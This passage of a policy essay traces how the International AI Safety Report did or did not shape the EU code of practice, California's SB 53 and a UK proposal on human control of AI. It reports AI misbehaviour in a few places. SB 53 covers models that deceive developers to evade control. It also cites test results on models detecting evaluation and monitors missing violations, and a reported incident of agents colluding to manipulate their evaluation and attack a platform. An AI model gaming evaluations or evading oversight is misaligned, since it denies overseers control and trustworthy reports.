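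Even a chair with no interest in loss of control would have struggled to leave it out of the code. But a recital creates no duties, and this one also lists bias, disinformation, threats to privacy and attacks on critical infrastructure. The chairs had to decide which of these risks every company must assess and which companies could treat more lightly. The table shows how their decisions changed.

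| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Treatment of loss of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Separate from automated AI research | Oliver and colleagues |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Renamed | Oliver and colleagues |
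| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Old name restored; now includes automated AI research | *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Defined as losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | *Code of Practice for GPAI* |

Discrimination was the most important risk to be dropped from the code's compulsory list. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was making the protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final version partly met their objection by requiring companies to consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights, among other things, but it did not return discrimination to the compulsory list.

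Loss of control stayed in the code through every round of drafting and became more specific. Over the same period, the number of commitments in the safety chapter fell from 16 in the third draft to ten, partly because some were merged. The chairs did not record who had asked for each change, so nobody can say precisely how far companies, governments or the chairs themselves were responsible. American officials wanted the whole code dropped, and in the summer of 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a pause in applying the Act, but neither campaign singled out loss of control.

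One reason may be that the rule required little new from the companies most affected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks that covered some version of the problem, and had promised in Seoul to maintain them. A duty to assess discrimination at scale would have been less familiar to them. If so, the chairs succeeded most easily when they wrote down what leading companies already did, and the companies' own worries about control helped as much as the chairs did.

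Bengio's influence is clearer in the chapter of the code that his group drafted. Its examples of suitable safeguards include techniques that give high-confidence, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. Very few companies had such techniques in 2025, but Bengio had co-written a 2024 paper proposing a research programme to develop them. The techniques are one entry in a list and nobody has to adopt them, which is also true of non-agentic AI in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

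The chapter does not appear to cite the International AI Safety Report. It refers companies to the AI Office, the EU's own scientific panel, and initiatives such as the international network of AI safety institutes for information about risks. The code had included loss of control since its first draft, and the report's January 2025 edition came out between the second and third. The connection between the two documents is Bengio and Privitera, who knew the report's contents and may have used them, though nothing in the text shows that they did.

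### Drafting obligations and assessing evidence

Bengio formally had more power over the International AI Safety Report, where he has the final say, than over the code. He was one of 13 people working on the code, the AI Office could reject it, and companies and governments had several months to change his mind. But the code has probably affected companies more than the report has, because those that sign it agree to do certain things.

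The drafters of a code also have to make decisions that Bengio's team could leave to readers. The report could record that experts disagree about loss of control, but a code has to specify whether companies must test for deception. The drafters put loss of control on the compulsory list without asking anyone to agree on how likely it is. The Commission was similarly brief in its press release, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes as saying that some models could carry "risks related to loss of control over the model".

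Only one person, an Irish nominee, recorded objections to the interim report, while the first draft of the code drew hundreds of submissions and later drafts drew pressure from Washington. This is good evidence that people thought the code had more power, because lobbyists have limited time and tend to spend it on documents that could cost their clients money.

The report may still have helped Bengio become chair of the working group. The AI Office appointed him about four months after the interim report appeared, and by then he was the obvious person to ask about the subject. But he might well have been appointed without having chaired the report, since he also had a Turing Award and the official biography introduces him by his work on deep learning.

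### California

The clearest citation comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes, and asked a group of academics for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

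The California governor's advisers organised their account of AI risks using the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. They adopted its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, along with most of its examples under each heading, including loss of control as a malfunction. The report therefore had a modest influence on the agenda, by shaping how the advisers framed the subject. They based their recommendations instead on the history of tobacco, energy and internet security, and argued for more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and independent checks on companies' claims.

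The citation is not fully independent, because both lead writers in California have contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford had helped to write the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and was also a vice-chair of the EU code. Bengio and colleagues list Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as a contributor to the 2026 edition. People often cite work they helped to produce because they know it well, so unprompted citations by officials with no connection to the report would be stronger evidence of its reach.

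Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. These are three of the advisers' four main ideas, and legislators acknowledged the group in the law's opening findings. They left out the fourth, independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030. Under the final law, companies only have to disclose how far they use outside evaluators.

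The law treats loss of control more concretely than either report. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way this could happen. A company must also tell the state if a model deceives the company to get around its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

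None of this required the International AI Safety Report, which SB 53 does not appear to mention. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the interim report. That bill already covered models that cause mass casualties while acting with little human oversight. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Bengio supported it publicly, writing to legislators with Geoffrey Hinton and others that August. His influence on Californian law is therefore easier to trace to his campaigning than to his chairmanship of the report. SB 53 also omits the report's broadest risk categories, bias, jobs and the environment, although the advisers included all three when they summarised the report's risks.

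### Burnham's call for human control

The British case is the most recent and should be the most likely to show the report's influence, because the UK helped produce it. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that humans must keep control of AI. He proposed four principles: control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI that serves the public good. The government wanted the G20 to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

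Burnham was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Bengio had raised the same subject at the UN that summer. But neither the press release nor Burnham's statement to MPs, in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), mentions the International AI Safety Report or the UN scientific panel.

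Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham on AI, published a longer extract of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, the prime minister credited the proposal to the AI Security Institute, other leaders, and conversations with AI companies, some of which had told him that "intervention is needed". He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also praised his predecessor Rishi Sunak for founding the institute, but did not mention Bengio's report, which Sunak's government had commissioned at the same summit.

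The most important document was a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham on 29 November. In the passages he read out, the institute called it highly uncertain how far AI self-improvement will go, but thought that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, a summary for a Pakistani technology site, says the letter was written by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's director and research director. They told Burnham that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

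Published accounts of the letter attribute its evidence to sources much fresher than an annual review of research:

- **Company figures.** Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.
- **The institute's own tests.** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of runs that someone was testing it. When the institute had it check records of another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known safety violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning.
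- **Outside evaluators.** METR estimated that the use of AI in research had roughly doubled the speed at which models improve, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog.
- **The Hugging Face attack.** The same blog says that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation, and that about 700 of them went on to attack the platform.

The UN panel had devoted its September brief to that attack. This is weak evidence of influence, since the institute follows such incidents closely and did not need the UN to tell it about one. The main warning, that capabilities are advancing faster than control, was also the first finding of the UN panel's July report, but by November it was widely repeated. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used nearly the same words in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published 12 days before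 Burnham spoke. The report's summary names neither assessment, and its opening pages rely on witnesses, the OECD and a speech by the head of MI5.

Byrne, who chairs that committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed its report. His claim is reasonable because the MPs had asked for independent verification, compulsory incident reporting and controls on how companies use models internally before release. Other events may also have prompted the principles. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that warnings from Anthropic staff led Darren Jones, a former minister, to write to Burnham, Guterres and the head of the OECD about a treaty on superintelligence. Three days before the hearing, there was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said involved AI.

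The International AI Safety Report could have had a less visible influence by gradually shaping how staff at the AI Security Institute think, which Carol Weiss called enlightenment. But the people who wrote the letter run an organisation that tests frontier models, and they would very likely have reached the same view from their own results. The institute's *Technical primer*, released on the day of the hearing, explains the feedback loop using what companies now do, and adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

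The science secretary sent a copy of Bengio's report to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, on the day the first full edition came out in January 2025. Onwurah was among the MPs questioning Burnham 22 months later. The covering letter from the science department (DSIT, 2025) opens with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, then introduces the report as the work of a "Turing Award-winning computer scientist". Ministers were proud of the report, but there is no sign in Burnham's proposal that they went on to use it.

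### Counting citations

Nobody seems to have published a count of the policy documents that cite either assessment. A researcher could produce one using Overton, a commercial database that collects documents from governments and think tanks and links them to the research they cite. The International AI Safety Report has changed its name since 2024, so the researcher would need to search for each edition by title. The results would also need careful interpretation, because such databases include many think-tank papers that officials may never have read.

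Counting citations would not settle whether the reports influenced policy. Officials also cite reports to support decisions they have already made, and Bengio and Privitera could bring what they knew to the EU code without citing their report.

Records of who asked for what would be more useful than a count. In Brussels, these would include the minutes of the workshops with AI companies, the 354 submissions on the first draft, and the AI Office's original proposal for the list of risks. Comparing that proposal with the first draft would show whether loss of control was already on the list when the chairs arrived.
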